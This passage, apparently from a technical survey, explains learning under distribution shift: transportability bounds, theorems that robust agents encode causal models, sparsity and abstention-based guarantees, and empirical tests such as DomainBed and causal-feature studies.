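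Now suppose the records omit the symptom. Resistance acts as a hidden common cause of treatment and survival, and the survival rate is no longer transportable. All the records show about the drug is that 29% of patients took it and 21.5% of all patients took it and survived. With the drug, the other 71% might all have died or all have survived, so the rate in the second hospital could be anything from 21.5% to 92.5%. Each value in this range is given by some causal model that fits the records, and more records would not narrow the range.

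### Bounding the error when transport fails

A range for a predictor's error can still be useful, and Jalaldoust and colleagues show how to calculate one. They call this partial transportability. The aim is to find the largest risk the predictor could have in any test environment consistent with the training data and the selection diagram.

When variables have finitely many values, one can respond to another in only finitely many ways. If X and Y are binary and X may affect Y, there are four possible responses in any given case: Y is always 0, always 1, equal to X or the opposite of X. The unknowns are the shares of these response types and their association with X. If the diagram implies that an environment and the test population have the same mechanism for Y, the four shares must be equal in both. Jalaldoust and colleagues prove that maximising the risk subject to all such constraints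 gives a tight upper bound.

One example has two training environments and a hidden common cause of X and Y. The test environment has the same mechanism for Y as the first training environment and the same mechanism for X as the second. The rule "predict the opposite of X" is wrong 9.5% of the time in the first training environment and 5.5% in the second. Under the equations that generate the data, it would also be wrong 9.5% of the time in the test environment.

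But the data also fit a world in which X has little effect on Y. Suppose Y is always 0, whatever X is, in 72.25% of cases, always 1 in 18.25%, and equal to X in the remaining 9.5%. In the first environment, the hidden cause sets X to 1 in all the always-0 cases and to 0 in all the always-1 cases, which makes the rule look accurate. In the test environment, as in the second training environment, X is 1 in 14% of cases. If Y is always 1 in all of those cases, the rule is wrong 95.75% of the time.

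Jalaldoust and colleagues report a worst-case error of 18% for this rule, which is too low under the constraints they state. They found it with Neural-TR, which uses neural networks to represent the unknown mechanisms and gradient-based training to search for the worst world. This search can stop at a local optimum and so understate the worst-case error. The theorem guarantees the bound only if the optimisation succeeds.

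The diagram can also justify using an effect of the label to predict it. In another simulated example, the label depends on ten observed causes and on a hidden variable that reverses it 20% of the time, so a predictor that uses the ten causes is wrong 20% of the time in every environment. Another variable copies the label 90% of the time and otherwise copies a feature whose mechanism can change. Under the diagram's assumptions, this copying mechanism is the same in every environment, so a predictor that outputs the copying variable is wrong at most 10% of the time in any test environment. A predictor that combines the causes with the changeable feature is wrong 1% to 2% of the time in training but 50% of the time in the test environment that Jalaldoust and colleagues simulate.

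They also propose Causal Robust Optimization (CRO), which trains a predictor to minimise worst-case risk. In each round, Neural-TR finds the worst test environment for the current predictor and generates data from it, and CRO then retrains the predictor to minimise its largest error on all the data generated so far. On Colored MNIST, with S pointing at colour, the first generated environment linked green almost perfectly to label 1. The predictor learned to use colour, so the next environment reversed the link. After training on both environments, the predictor used shape instead.

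| Method | Estimated worst-case error |
|---|---|
| ERM | 95% |
| Group DRO (minimises the error in the worst training environment) | 90% |
| IRM | 65% |
| Classifier trained on grey images | 25% |
| CRO | 25% |

An error of 25% is the best possible here. But CRO received a diagram that identified colour as the unstable feature, and ERM, group DRO and IRM did not. The comparison therefore shows how much the diagram helps a method that can use it. As Jalaldoust and colleagues acknowledge, it does not show that CRO is a better algorithm.

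### A robust agent's choices reveal a causal model

So causal knowledge can be enough for robustness, but that does not make it necessary. Transportability theory assumes that all prior knowledge takes the form of causal assumptions, whereas neural networks have many other inductive biases that might also make them robust. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a converse, that robustness requires causal knowledge, without assuming anything about how the agent works or was trained.

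Their agent observes some variables, makes one decision and receives a utility that depends on the decision and the environment. Its regret is the difference between its expected utility and that of the best policy for the same environment. The shifts are "local" interventions, which change a variable in a way that depends only on its own value, for example by fixing it, flipping it or adding a constant. A mixture applies several such interventions at random with given probabilities. The agent receives a description of the shift along with its usual observations. The theorem assumes the following:

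- Each variable has finitely many values, and the model of the environment includes all common causes, although the agent may observe only some of the variables.
- The decision does not affect any environment variable that influences the utility. This is true of most prediction tasks.
- No single policy is optimal for every possible distribution of the environment.
- The agent's regret is at most δ under every mixture of local interventions on the environment's variables, including the hidden ones. The shifts can also hide some of the agent's observations.

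If δ = 0, then for almost all such tasks the agent's policies determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of all variables that directly or indirectly influence the utility. If δ is small but positive, the policies determine an approximate model. The errors in the model's probabilities grow linearly with δ, and it may omit weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

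The proof extracts the model by finding points at which the agent is indifferent between two decisions. Suppose an agent gets utility 1 for correctly predicting whether a patient recovers and 0 otherwise. An investigator wants to know p, the probability of recovery if everyone is treated, but can only observe the agent's predictions. The investigator describes to the agent a mixed shift in which every patient is treated and, with probability 1 − q, something also prevents recovery. The probability of recovery is then q·p, so an optimal agent predicts recovery if q·p is above one half. If the agent changes its prediction at q*, then p = 1/(2q*).

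In world B, the agent changes its prediction at q = 2/3, so p = 3/4. In world A, it is indifferent at q = 1, so p = 1/2. In the world where the treatment is harmful, it never predicts recovery, and the investigator has to instead use a mixture that sometimes forces recovery. The agent's choices thus distinguish three worlds that the observational data could not distinguish. An agent with regret of up to 0.1 might change its prediction anywhere between q = 0.60 and q = 0.73 in world B, so the investigator's estimate of p would be between 0.68 and 0.83.

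To recover the whole model, the investigator applies the same idea to one variable at a time while interventions hold the others fixed. This gives the variable's distribution for each setting of its direct causes. If changing one of the fixed variables alters this distribution, the diagram needs an arrow from that fixed variable to the one being studied. The procedure starts with the variables that directly affect the utility and works backwards, so each step has only one unknown probability.

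The words "almost all" exclude tasks in which a variable has an effect that never matters to the agent. For example, suppose X determines only the variance of Y, and the utility is the decision plus Y. Changing X then does not affect expected utility, so the best decision contains no information about X.

### Joining the two theorems

Worlds A and B produce the same observational data, but low regret requires different choices in each. So without further assumptions, no learner with only observational data can guarantee low regret under all local interventions.

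Richens and Everitt draw a similar conclusion about ordinary supervised learning. If the label causes the feature, a learner that adapts to known interventions on either variable must have information about the direction of causation. The joint distribution of the two variables does not reveal this direction without further assumptions, such as assumptions about the form of the noise. Unlabelled data from shifted environments can help, because intervening on the label changes the feature's distribution only if the label affects the feature. Since adaptation requires this causal information, known impossibility results for causal discovery also limit adaptation.

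The theorem does not imply that training will produce a robust agent, since rewarding robustness cannot add information that the data lack. It also does not specify when the agent obtains its causal information. An agent that could retrain on plenty of labelled data from each new environment would achieve low regret with no prior causal knowledge, because the new data would supply that knowledge. The information must already be in the agent's policy only if the agent has to respond without new data.

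Low regret is also a stricter requirement than low worst-case risk. On Colored MNIST, a classifier that uses only shape has a worst-case accuracy of 75%, the best possible under broad enough shifts. But an agent that learns colour now agrees with the label only 10% of the time can predict the opposite of what colour indicates and be right 90% of the time, so the shape classifier has a regret of 15 percentage points. The theorem therefore does not apply to the shape classifier with a small δ. A predictor can safely ignore an unstable feature without the causal model that an agent needs to perform as well as possible under each known shift.

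How much causal knowledge robustness requires also depends on the range of shifts. Suppose the only possible shift is random recolouring of the images. Predicting the label from shape is then optimal whether shape causes the label or the label causes shape, so an agent can have zero regret without any information about the causal direction. The direction would matter if someone also replaced the shapes, because the new shapes would predict the label only if shape were its cause. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to a smaller set of shifts still encode some causal knowledge, though less than the full causal model.

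### Agents that act over many steps

The assumption that decisions do not affect the environment excludes robots, cars and most other agents that act in the world. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove that robust agents must have learned a causal model even without this assumption, and give an algorithm for extracting that model.

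Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replace robustness to shifts with competence at many goals. The environment has finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe and reach, and each action leads to the next state with fixed probabilities. A goal of depth n is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. Suppose that for every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Its policy then determines each transition probability P with an error of at most

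√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The extraction again relies on making the agent choose between two goals at the start, for example that a certain action will lead to a certain state at most k times in n attempts, or more than k times. A competent agent switches its choice when k is near n·P, where P is the probability that the action leads to that state. If it switches around k = 30 with 100 attempts, P is about 0.3.

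If P is 0.5 and the agent achieves half the best possible success rate, the maximum error is 0.1 at depth 101. Even an agent that often fails must therefore encode an accurate model if it can pursue long sequences of subgoals. At depth 2 the maximum error is 1, so the bound gives no information about P. Rare transitions are also hard to recover. At depth 101, the maximum error for a transition with probability 0.01 is 0.02, so the agent could behave as if the transition never happened.

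Richens and colleagues also prove that agents with only immediate goals need no such model. An agent that cares only about the next state has to know which action is most likely to reach the goal, but not how likely that action is to succeed. Even if the agent is optimal for every goal of this kind, its policy places no useful bound on any transition probability.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) relaxes the assumption of competence at every goal and requires only low average regret over a specified set of forced choices. The agent may also act at random. Nayebi argues that choosing the worse of two options with very different chances of success adds a lot of regret, so an agent with low average regret can't do it often. If the options succeed 75% and 25% of the time, always choosing the worse one gives a regret of two thirds, measured as a fraction of the best success rate.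 An agent with a regret of 2% on this choice therefore chooses wrongly only 3% of the time.

The model recovered this way contains less causal information than the one in Richens and Everitt's theorem. It predicts what each action will do to the whole state, but Nayebi points out that it does not generally specify how variables within the same state affect one another. It also cannot be used to answer questions at the imagining layer, such as what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently.

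When the agent sees only part of the state, even the transition probabilities may be impossible to recover, because different hidden dynamics can lead to the same observable behaviour on every goal up to a given depth. Nayebi proves that low regret still requires a memory that separates histories with sufficiently different predictions about the tested outcomes, though the memory can omit distinctions that no goal tests. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) also extends the earlier theorem and shows that less general agents already contain enough information to compute a model.

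Some experiments suggest that a model of the environment can be extracted from agents that don't meet the theorems' assumptions. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) recovers an environment's dynamics from the Q-values of agents with no explicit model of it. Q-values are an agent's estimates of the future reward from each action. The method was accurate in several simulated environments, even with sets of goals that fell well short of what its guarantee requires.

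*Math for AI safety* (2026) observes that Richens and Everitt's theorem leaves open whether, and how, an agent internally represents the causal model that can be extracted from its behaviour. The extraction algorithm needs unlimited exact queries to the agent's policy. The investigator must also know the agent's utility function, because the same behaviour fits many combinations of a goal and a model. *Math for AI safety* lists recovering world models from behaviour among its open problems.

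## Guarantees that rest on sparsity, feature choices or abstention

A learner can rule out a second world without a causal diagram by assuming that the true rule depends on few features or takes a simple form in known coordinates. A learner that may decline to predict can guarantee a low error rate without assuming anything about how the inputs will change, though it must still assume something about the labels.

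### Rules that depend on few features

Aaronson and colleagues call a rule k-sparse if its output depends on at most k of the n features in the input. Their theorem assumes that one k-sparse rule f gives the correct labels in both training and test. The learner picks any k-sparse rule h that fits all its training examples. Let A be the set of features that f or h uses. If the features in A have the same joint distribution in training and test, then with probability at least 1 − δ the test error of h is at most ε, provided the number of training examples is at least

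C · (v + k log n)/ε · log(1/(δε)).

Here C is a constant and v is the VC dimension of the rules available for a fixed set of k features. The features outside A can change in any way.

The proof first shows that h and f disagree equally often in training and test, because whether they disagree on an input depends only on the features in A. A standard bound then limits how often a rule that fits the sample can be wrong on the training distribution. The k log n term arises because the learner doesn't know which features matter. It grows slowly, only doubling when the number of features goes from a thousand to a million.

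Aaronson and colleagues apply this to Goodman's riddle. A learner predicts whether a stone is green or blue from two features, the date and whether the stone is an emerald or a sapphire. All its examples come from before a date T. The rule "emeralds are green" fits them, and so does a rule that reverses its answers from T onwards. The first rule uses only the type of stone, while the second also uses the date. With k = 1 the learner can't choose the second rule, and the guarantee extends past T because the date is not in A. With k = 2 it might choose the second rule, and the guarantee doesn't cover later stones because the date is now in A and its distribution has changed.

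The choice of features matters as much as the preference for few of them. If the learner receives the date and a feature that matches the stone's kind before T but is the opposite of it afterwards, the reversing rule needs one feature and the ordinary rule needs two. The preference for fewer features then selects the wrong rule. In photographs, no small set of pixels determines whether an animal is a cat, so the theorem is useful only after the pixels have been converted into suitable features.

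### Two features that always agree

A second version of the theorem allows the training and test distributions on A to differ. Let r be the smallest ratio of training probability to test probability among events that involve only the features in A and have a test probability of at least ε. If r is positive, the guarantee still holds, but the required sample grows by a factor of slightly more than 1/r.

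In a version of Colored MNIST without noise, shape always gives the label and colour always matches shape in training. "Follow shape" and "follow colour" both fit the training data and both use one feature, so sparsity doesn't favour either. Suppose colour never matches shape in the test. Each feature on its own still takes its two values with equal probability, but a mismatch has probability 0 in training and 1 in the test. If the learner chose colour, r is 0 and no sample is large enough. If it chose shape, A contains only shape and the guarantee holds, but the learner cannot determine which case it is in.

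A few exceptions in training would change this. If colour did not match shape in one in a thousand training images, r would be 0.001. A sample of 3,000 images would then have a 95% chance of containing a mismatch, and a single mismatch rules out the colour rule.

That remedy is unavailable when labels are noisy. When no rule is perfect, the bound on the test error becomes (opt + λ)/r + ε, where opt is the lowest training error of any k-sparse rule and λ is again the smallest sum of training and test errors. In the two-bit version of the real Colored MNIST, colour gives an opt of 15% and shape gives a λ of 50%. Shape and colour disagree in 32.5% of training images and 70% of test images, so r is 0.46. The bound is therefore about 140%, which places no limit on the error because an error rate cannot exceed 100%.

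### Low-dimensional subspaces

Sparsity also depends on the coordinates. Rotating the inputs can make a rule that used one feature depend on all of them. Aaronson and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to rules of the form g(Wx), where W is a matrix with k rows, so the output depends on only k linear combinations of the inputs. The set A becomes the subspace spanned by the rows of the matrices for f and h, and the data need to overlap only after projection onto that subspace.

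This freedom greatly increases the VC dimension. For rules that compare a weighted sum of inputs with a cut-off, the theorem's bound on the VC dimension is 223 if the sum uses three inputs out of 1,000. If the sum can use any direction in the input space, the VC dimension is 1,001. With a million inputs, the two figures are about 430 and 1,000,001. The function g must also be restricted. Even a single fixed g that switches between 0 and 1 at every integer gives an infinite VC dimension, because a suitable direction can encode any labelling of arbitrarily many points. Limiting g to a fixed number of polynomial pieces of bounded degree, which covers many neural networks, keeps the dimension finite and roughly proportional to n.

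Aaronson and colleagues also tested sparsity on census data. They trained models on Californians to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, and tested them on Texans. A penalty controlled how many of the 711 input columns each model used. In Texas, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) peaked at 86.8% with about 100 columns and fell to 77.3% with about 700. On held-out Californians, the same two models scored 87.5% and 87.6%. The denser models used columns whose frequencies differed more between the states. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't verify the theorem's condition, because they compared columns one at a time and don't know which features the true rule uses. Choosing a model by its accuracy on held-out Californians would have selected one with about 450 columns, rather than the one with about 100 that did best in Texas.

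### Committing to features and a model class

To predict on inputs outside the training range, a learner needs some commitment about how the rule continues. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) defines this commitment as a transformation of the inputs, a transformation of the labels, and a class of models that connects the two.

The paper's impossibility argument concerns two candidate functions that nearly agree on the training range. Let *a* be the root-mean-square difference between them there, and suppose the labels contain normal noise with standard deviation σ. For any procedure that uses n training examples to choose between the candidates, there is a candidate for which its chance of choosing correctly is at most

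Φ(√n · a/(2σ)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. For fixed inputs, the task is to tell apart two normal distributions with the same spread, and the best possible success rate at that task has an exact formula. Cross-validation, which scores models on held-out parts of the training data, is one such procedure and obeys the same limit.

With *a* = 0.071 and σ = 0.5, the limit is 84% for n = 200 and 99.9% for n = 2,000. So this limit comes from a shortage of data, unlike those in the two-worlds proofs. The exception is when *a* is exactly zero, as it is for the two drug effects that differ only above the highest training dose.

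The simplest experiment trains a network on the sine function between −π and π and tests it between π and 3π. A network that received x had an average test error of 156% of the average size of the correct value. An identical network that received sin x and cos x did equally well on the training range and had a test error of only 0.3%, which is unsurprising because supplying sin x nearly supplies the answer. A polynomial of degree 9 also follows the sine closely on the training range but diverges from it on the test range. Measured against that polynomial instead of the sine, the second network's test error was 99.8%.

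Aguilar and colleagues found that the right features were not enough without a suitable model class. The table gives test errors in the same relative units.

| Task | Right features, linear model | Right features, neural network | Raw inputs, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine function | 0.0% | 0.3% | 156% |
| x², trained on 1 to 2, tested on 2 to 10 | 3.2% | 83% | 85% |
| Simulated chemical reaction | 0.0% | 17% | 24% |
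| Orbital periods of planets | 3.8% | 61% | 79% |

In the last task, the models learned from planets that orbit at less than half the Earth's distance from the Sun, and were tested on planets further out. Kepler's third law makes the logarithm of the period a linear function of the logarithms of the orbit's size and the star's mass, so a linear model extrapolates correctly. The network was given the same logarithms, but the test data still included values larger than any in training. In the sine task, by contrast, sin x and cos x repeat, so every test input has the same features as some training input and the network never has to extrapolate.

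The right features and model class also require enough data. In a synthetic task with d periodic inputs, they failed unless the sample had roughly 4^d examples, which is 256 for four inputs and about 65,000 for eight. Partly correct features can also do harm. With four interacting inputs, networks given the right features for only some of them had test errors of 0.50 to 0.60, compared with 0.35 for a network given raw inputs. When the features had a frequency 10% too low, the error on the training range was slightly lower than with the correct features, but the test error was about 30 times higher.

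Correct features are "necessary" only in a loose sense, because a predictor's assumptions can also come from elsewhere, such as its pretraining. TimesFM, a pretrained forecasting model, continued the sine curve from raw values with an error of 8.9%. It produced nearly the same continuation when the data came from the polynomial, so its bias happened to suit the sine curve. In a medical task, a network trained on tissue images from three hospitals ranked a tumour image above a normal one 99.8% of the time on those hospitals' images, but only 75% of the time at a new hospital. Correcting the colours with a physical model of the stains raised this to 98%, and standardising each image's colour channels without such a model worked equally well.

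A practical way to choose between commitments is to validate them on data from just beyond the training range, where their predictions start to diverge. In 300 trials with the sine function, this method always selected the periodic features, while cross-validation selected them 81% of the time. The method requires labels from outside the training range, and the candidates must include the correct commitment.

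### Declining to predict

A learner can avoid committing to one continuation if it is allowed to abstain. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, study a learner that has labelled training examples and unlabelled test inputs, and may reject any input instead of labelling it. They call the task PQ learning, after their letters for the two distributions. For any pair of distributions, with high probability, the learner must meet two conditions:

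- At most a fraction ε of test inputs are both accepted and mislabelled.
- The learner rejects at most a fraction ε of inputs from the training distribution.

Suppose the label is 1 inside some unknown interval and 0 outside it. The training examples with label 1 run from 2 to 5, and the nearest examples with label 0 are at 1 and 7. The learner can safely label everything except inputs between 1 and 2 or between 5 and 7, which it rejects. If every training example has label 0, the interval could lie in any gap between them. The learner can't reject every gap, so it uses the unlabelled test inputs to find which gaps contain many of them.

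Their algorithm, Rejectron, applies this idea to any class of rules with a finite VC dimension:

1. Choose a rule h from the class that fits the training data.
2. Among the rules that agree with h on every training example, find the one that disagrees with h on the most test inputs not yet rejected.
3. If they disagree on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, reject every input on which they disagree and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

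The true rule fits the training data, so it is always among the candidates in step 2. When the algorithm stops, therefore, at most a fraction ε of the test inputs are ones that it has not rejected and on which h disagrees with the true rule. Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. No round rejects a training example, so the learner will seldom reject new inputs from the training distribution.

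With n training examples, n test inputs and a VC dimension of v, both rates shrink roughly as √(v/n). Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no learner can do better in general. For v = 10 and n = 1,000,000, their theorem guarantees with 99% probability that the test error is at most 6.8% and the rejection rate on the training distribution is at most 3.4%. Without a shift, the error would shrink much faster, roughly as v/n.

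### Why this is consistent with the impossibility theorems

The theorems of Ben-David and colleagues concern learners that must label every input. In their example with odd and even points, the training data don't determine whether the even points have label 0 or 1. If the class contains exactly those two labellings, Rejectron rejects every even point. It makes no errors and rejects nothing from the training distribution, so it meets both conditions without labelling any test input. In the noise-free version of Colored MNIST, it rejects the images whose colour and shape don't match.

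The guarantee requires the class to contain the true rule. Suppose the class consists of thresholds, as in the original example. Every threshold that fits the odd points gives label 0 to all the even points, so Rejectron finds no disagreement and rejects nothing. If the even points have label 1, Rejectron's predictions are wrong on all of them.

Kalai and Kanade (2021) note in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* that PQ learning provably requires both abstention and unlabelled test inputs. Without the test inputs, an adversary who finds one mistake can repeat it indefinitely. Goldwasser and colleagues demonstrated this with handwritten letters by adding thousands of barely altered copies of one misclassified image per letter to the test set. SelectiveNet, a network that learns what to reject using only training data, had worked well on unfamiliar capital letters but failed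 on the repeated images. A simple method that learned to tell training images from test images worked in both cases.

### What rejection costs

No learner can guarantee that it will reject few test inputs. Its rejection rate on the test distribution is at most its rate on the training distribution plus the total variation distance between the two. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. If it is 0.3 and the learner rejects 1% of training inputs, the learner may reject up to 31% of test inputs. For the odd and even points the distance is 1, so the bound does not rule out rejecting every test input. A more useful bound applies when the distributions overlap. If no input is more than ten times as common in the test distribution as in training, a learner that rejects 1% of training inputs rejects at most 10% of test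 inputs.

The classifier may also abstain mostly on people who are rare in the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues advise against PQ learning in such cases. They would prefer more diverse training data, or no classifier at all, when, for example, a classifier that infers gender from photographs is inaccurate on dark-skinned faces.

Rejectron is also computationally demanding, because step 2 requires finding the best rule for data that no rule fits perfectly, which is intractable even for many simple classes. Kalai and Kanade reduce this requirement with an algorithm called Slice-and-Dice. It splits the inputs by the label an initial classifier gives them. Within each part, it trains further classifiers to pick out test inputs but almost no training inputs, and rejects what they pick out.

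A small example shows why the split is needed. Suppose each rule in the class is a line through the origin of a plane, with label 1 on one side. The training inputs are a point u and its opposite −u, and the test set adds another point v and its opposite −v. The learner must reject v and −v because the training labels don't determine theirs. But a line through the origin always puts opposite points on opposite sides, so no rule in the class can separate one pair from the other. After the split, each part contains one point from each pair, and a line through the origin can separate the two points.

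Slice-and-Dice needs only a learner that tolerates noise in one direction, and Kalai and Kanade prove that PQ learning is exactly as hard as that kind of learning. PQ learning is still hard, because an efficient PQ learner for conjunctions (rules of the form "all these conditions hold") would solve a long-standing open problem in learning theory.

### Accepting or rejecting a whole test set

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, study a learner that either rejects the whole test set or accepts it and returns a classifier. If the learner accepts, the classifier must have low test error, and it must accept if the training and test inputs have the same distribution. If a tenth of a hospital's scans came from a new machine, a PQ learner could reject those scans alone, while a testable learner might reject all of them. The definition allows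 it to reject even when the shift is harmless.

In return, efficient algorithms exist for many classes, provided the training inputs follow a convenient distribution such as a Gaussian. One method compares the training and test averages of products of input features, up to a fixed number of factors. If any averages differ noticeably, it rejects the test data. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial to the training data and predicts with its sign. The squared difference between two polynomials is a polynomial, so matching these averages ensures that two polynomials that are close on the training data are also close on the test data. The method therefore works for rules that polynomials approximate well enough, including small decision trees. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extends testable learning to neural networks. *Tolerant Algorithms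 for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gives efficient algorithms that reject individual inputs, again for suitable training distributions.

Without assumptions about the training distribution, deciding whether to reject a whole test set is no easier than deciding which inputs to reject. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, prove that any efficient testable learner can be turned into an efficient PQ learner. When a testable learner rejects a test set, it has detected a difference between two samples. The proof turns that difference into a weak test for single inputs and applies it repeatedly to divide the input space into regions. In some regions the testable learner accepts, and its classifier supplies the labels. In others nearly all the data come from the test distribution, and the PQ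 learner rejects the inputs. The remaining regions contain so few test inputs that their labels hardly matter. The known hardness results for PQ learning therefore apply to testable learning too. For rules that compare a weighted sum with a cut-off, a learner can avoid this hardness if it may ask for the labels of inputs of its choice before it sees the test set.

### Policies that know when to stop

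*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends abstention to agents that act over many steps. The learner sees an expert's states and actions in a training environment, but only the expert's states in the test environment. It follows one policy that fits the training data and compares it with a small set of other policies that also fit, called validators. It stops as soon as any validator would act differently.

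If the expert's policy is deterministic, about 100 validators will miss a given rival's first disagreement on at most 1% of the test trajectories, on average. The number of validators needed doesn't depend on the length of the task or on how many policies fit. If 100 validators and one rival are drawn from the same distribution over policies, then by symmetry the rival is strictly the first to depart from the base policy at most once in 101 times. A game-theoretic argument then gives a way to choose validators that works against every rival, including the expert's own policy.

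The resulting agent rarely stops in the training environment, and in the test environment it does nearly as well as the expert until it stops. The guarantee doesn't cover what happens afterwards, which is reasonable for a car that can pull over in a blizzard but less so for one that has to stop in a tunnel.

### Changes in the labelling rule

A learner cannot use unlabelled inputs to detect a change that affects only the labels. Goldwasser and colleagues consider a filter for illegal images and note that their guarantee no longer holds if the law changes. If the images stay the same, a testable learner has to accept them, and a PQ learner can reject at most a fraction ε of them. Both may be wrong about every image they accept.

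Weaker assumptions about the labels give weaker guarantees. Suppose we know only that some rule in the class has an error of at most η on both distributions. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no learner can then guarantee that its test error and its rejection rate on the training distribution will both be below √(η/8). This limit is 5% when η = 2%, and 18% in Colored MNIST, where the shape rule is wrong 25% of the time.

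Colored MNIST also shows why rejecting unfamiliar or ambiguous inputs may not help. All four combinations of shape and colour are common in training, so none is unfamiliar. The learner could reject every image whose shape and colour indicate different labels, which would remove about a third of the training images. But among the images it keeps, the label indicated by both shape and colour is correct for 94% of training images and only 25% of test images.

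## How far the theorems describe trained models

A two-worlds proof can use whichever pair of worlds is hardest for the learner. The main objection to applying the theorems is that real shifts aren't chosen this way. They may be mild, and neural networks may have inductive biases that suit the tasks people give them. Ordinary training could then work well most of the time, even though no guarantee is possible. Whether it does depends on how often relations between features and labels break in practice, and on which predictors training tends to find among those that fit the data.

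### Ordinary training against specialised methods

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) provided some of the best-known evidence for the objection. They used their test suite, DomainBed, to compare ERM with eight methods designed for unseen environments, including IRM, on seven collections of images. They hid each environment in turn, trained on the others, and tried 20 random settings of hyperparameters such as the learning rate. They ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

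With settings chosen on held-out data from the training environments, ERM averaged 67.0% accuracy. The best specialised method, which matches the mean and covariance of the features across environments, averaged 67.2%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that ERM did so well because they used larger networks, strong data augmentation and careful tuning. ERM matched the other methods but was still not robust. On Terra Incognita, a collection of wildlife photographs, it scored 47.2%, and no method scored above 49.3%.

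Most of these collections also don't test the kind of shift the theorems address. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in all of them except Colored MNIST, the environment changes the images but probably not how an image relates to its label. On Colored MNIST, the result depends on the method used to choose hyperparameters.

| Data used to choose hyperparameters | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST | ERM, all seven | IRM, all seven |
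|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data from the training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Each training environment left out in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| Data from the test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

The Colored MNIST figures are averages over three choices of hidden environment. Colour agrees with the label 90%, 80% and 10% of the time in the three environments. If the 90% or 80% environment is hidden, the pooled training data include the 10% environment, so colour agrees with the label at most half the time. ERM should then follow shape and score about 75%. If the 10% environment is hidden, ERM should follow colour and score about 10%. The expected average is 53%, close to the 52.0% in the first row.

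IRM has a clear advantage only when researchers choose hyperparameters using data from the test environment. When colour misleads, choosing them with validation data from the training environments favours networks that use colour over robust ones. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe choosing hyperparameters as a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model, with its own assumptions about how the test data relate to the training data. The DomainBed results therefore support the objection on six collections, while the results on the seventh are much as the theorems suggest.

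Results were similar on medical data with artificial shifts. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), specialised methods had a significant advantage over ERM only when the spurious correlation was extreme. In that case, ERM relied on the correlation completely and did worse than chance when it reversed. The specialised methods did better, but still much worse than a model trained without the correlation.

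Vuong and colleagues report that specialised methods still don't consistently beat ERM in fair comparisons, but that ensembles do, by a large margin. An ensemble combines several networks, or averages one network's weights from different points in training. They argue that a representation has to keep all the input's information about the stable features, because a classifier can't recover what the representation discards. Penalising differences between environments can remove some of this information, whereas ensembles help to preserve it. The impossibility theorems don't rule out such gains, which come from making better use of information the learner already has.

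### Causal features in tabular data

Another approach to robustness is to use only features that cause the label. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this approach on 16 tasks with tabular data, such as predicting a person's income or whether a hospital will readmit a patient. For each task, they used published research to pick "causal" features, which almost certainly affect the label and are unlikely to be affected by it. They also picked a broader set of "arguably causal" features, whose influence on the label is only plausible or may run both ways.

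In the diabetes task, the environments are groups of people of different races. Four of the 25 features are causal, including education and former smoking, and 17 are at least arguably causal. Another six, including high blood pressure, are effects of diabetes. Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models across the 16 tasks and found the following:

- In all 16 tasks, up to statistical error, models that used every feature had the highest accuracy in both the training environments and the new ones.
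- In seven tasks, models that used only causal features lost significantly more accuracy in the new environments than models that used every feature. They lost less in only one task, where they simply predicted the most common label.
- In all five tasks with features that were effects of the label, adding these to the causal features improved accuracy in the new environments.
- IRM and similar methods never improved on standard models trained on the arguably causal features, in the eight tasks with enough training environments to run them.

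Nastl and Hardt say that their findings are consistent with the theory but suggest that its assumptions seldom hold in data of this kind. Predicting from a label's direct causes is worst-case optimal only if the learner observes all of them and the other variables can shift a great deal. A list of four causes of diabetes surely omits some, and the shifts between groups may be mild.

One simple explanation for the success of models that use every feature is that if each environment is a reweighting of the others, and no case has zero weight, the best classifier for one environment is the best for all. This holds if the weights depend only on the features (covariate shift with shared support), but it can fail if they also depend on the label. In Colored MNIST, for example, every combination of shape, colour and label occurs in every environment, yet the best classifier is not the same in all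 of them.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that many of the features Nastl and Hardt called causal were not stable. In the income task, place of birth and race were among the features whose relation to the label changed most between environments, while for many non-causal features that relation barely changed. They conclude that either the causal classification was wrong or there were hidden common causes.

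They also simulated data in which a causal feature x and a vector r of other features predict the label:

y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise with variance 1.

Here a and b are fixed, and s is 1 in training. A model with all the features did better in the test when s stayed at 1, and a model with x alone did better when s became −1. (Read as a structural equation, the formula would make r a cause of y too, but the errors are the same either way.)

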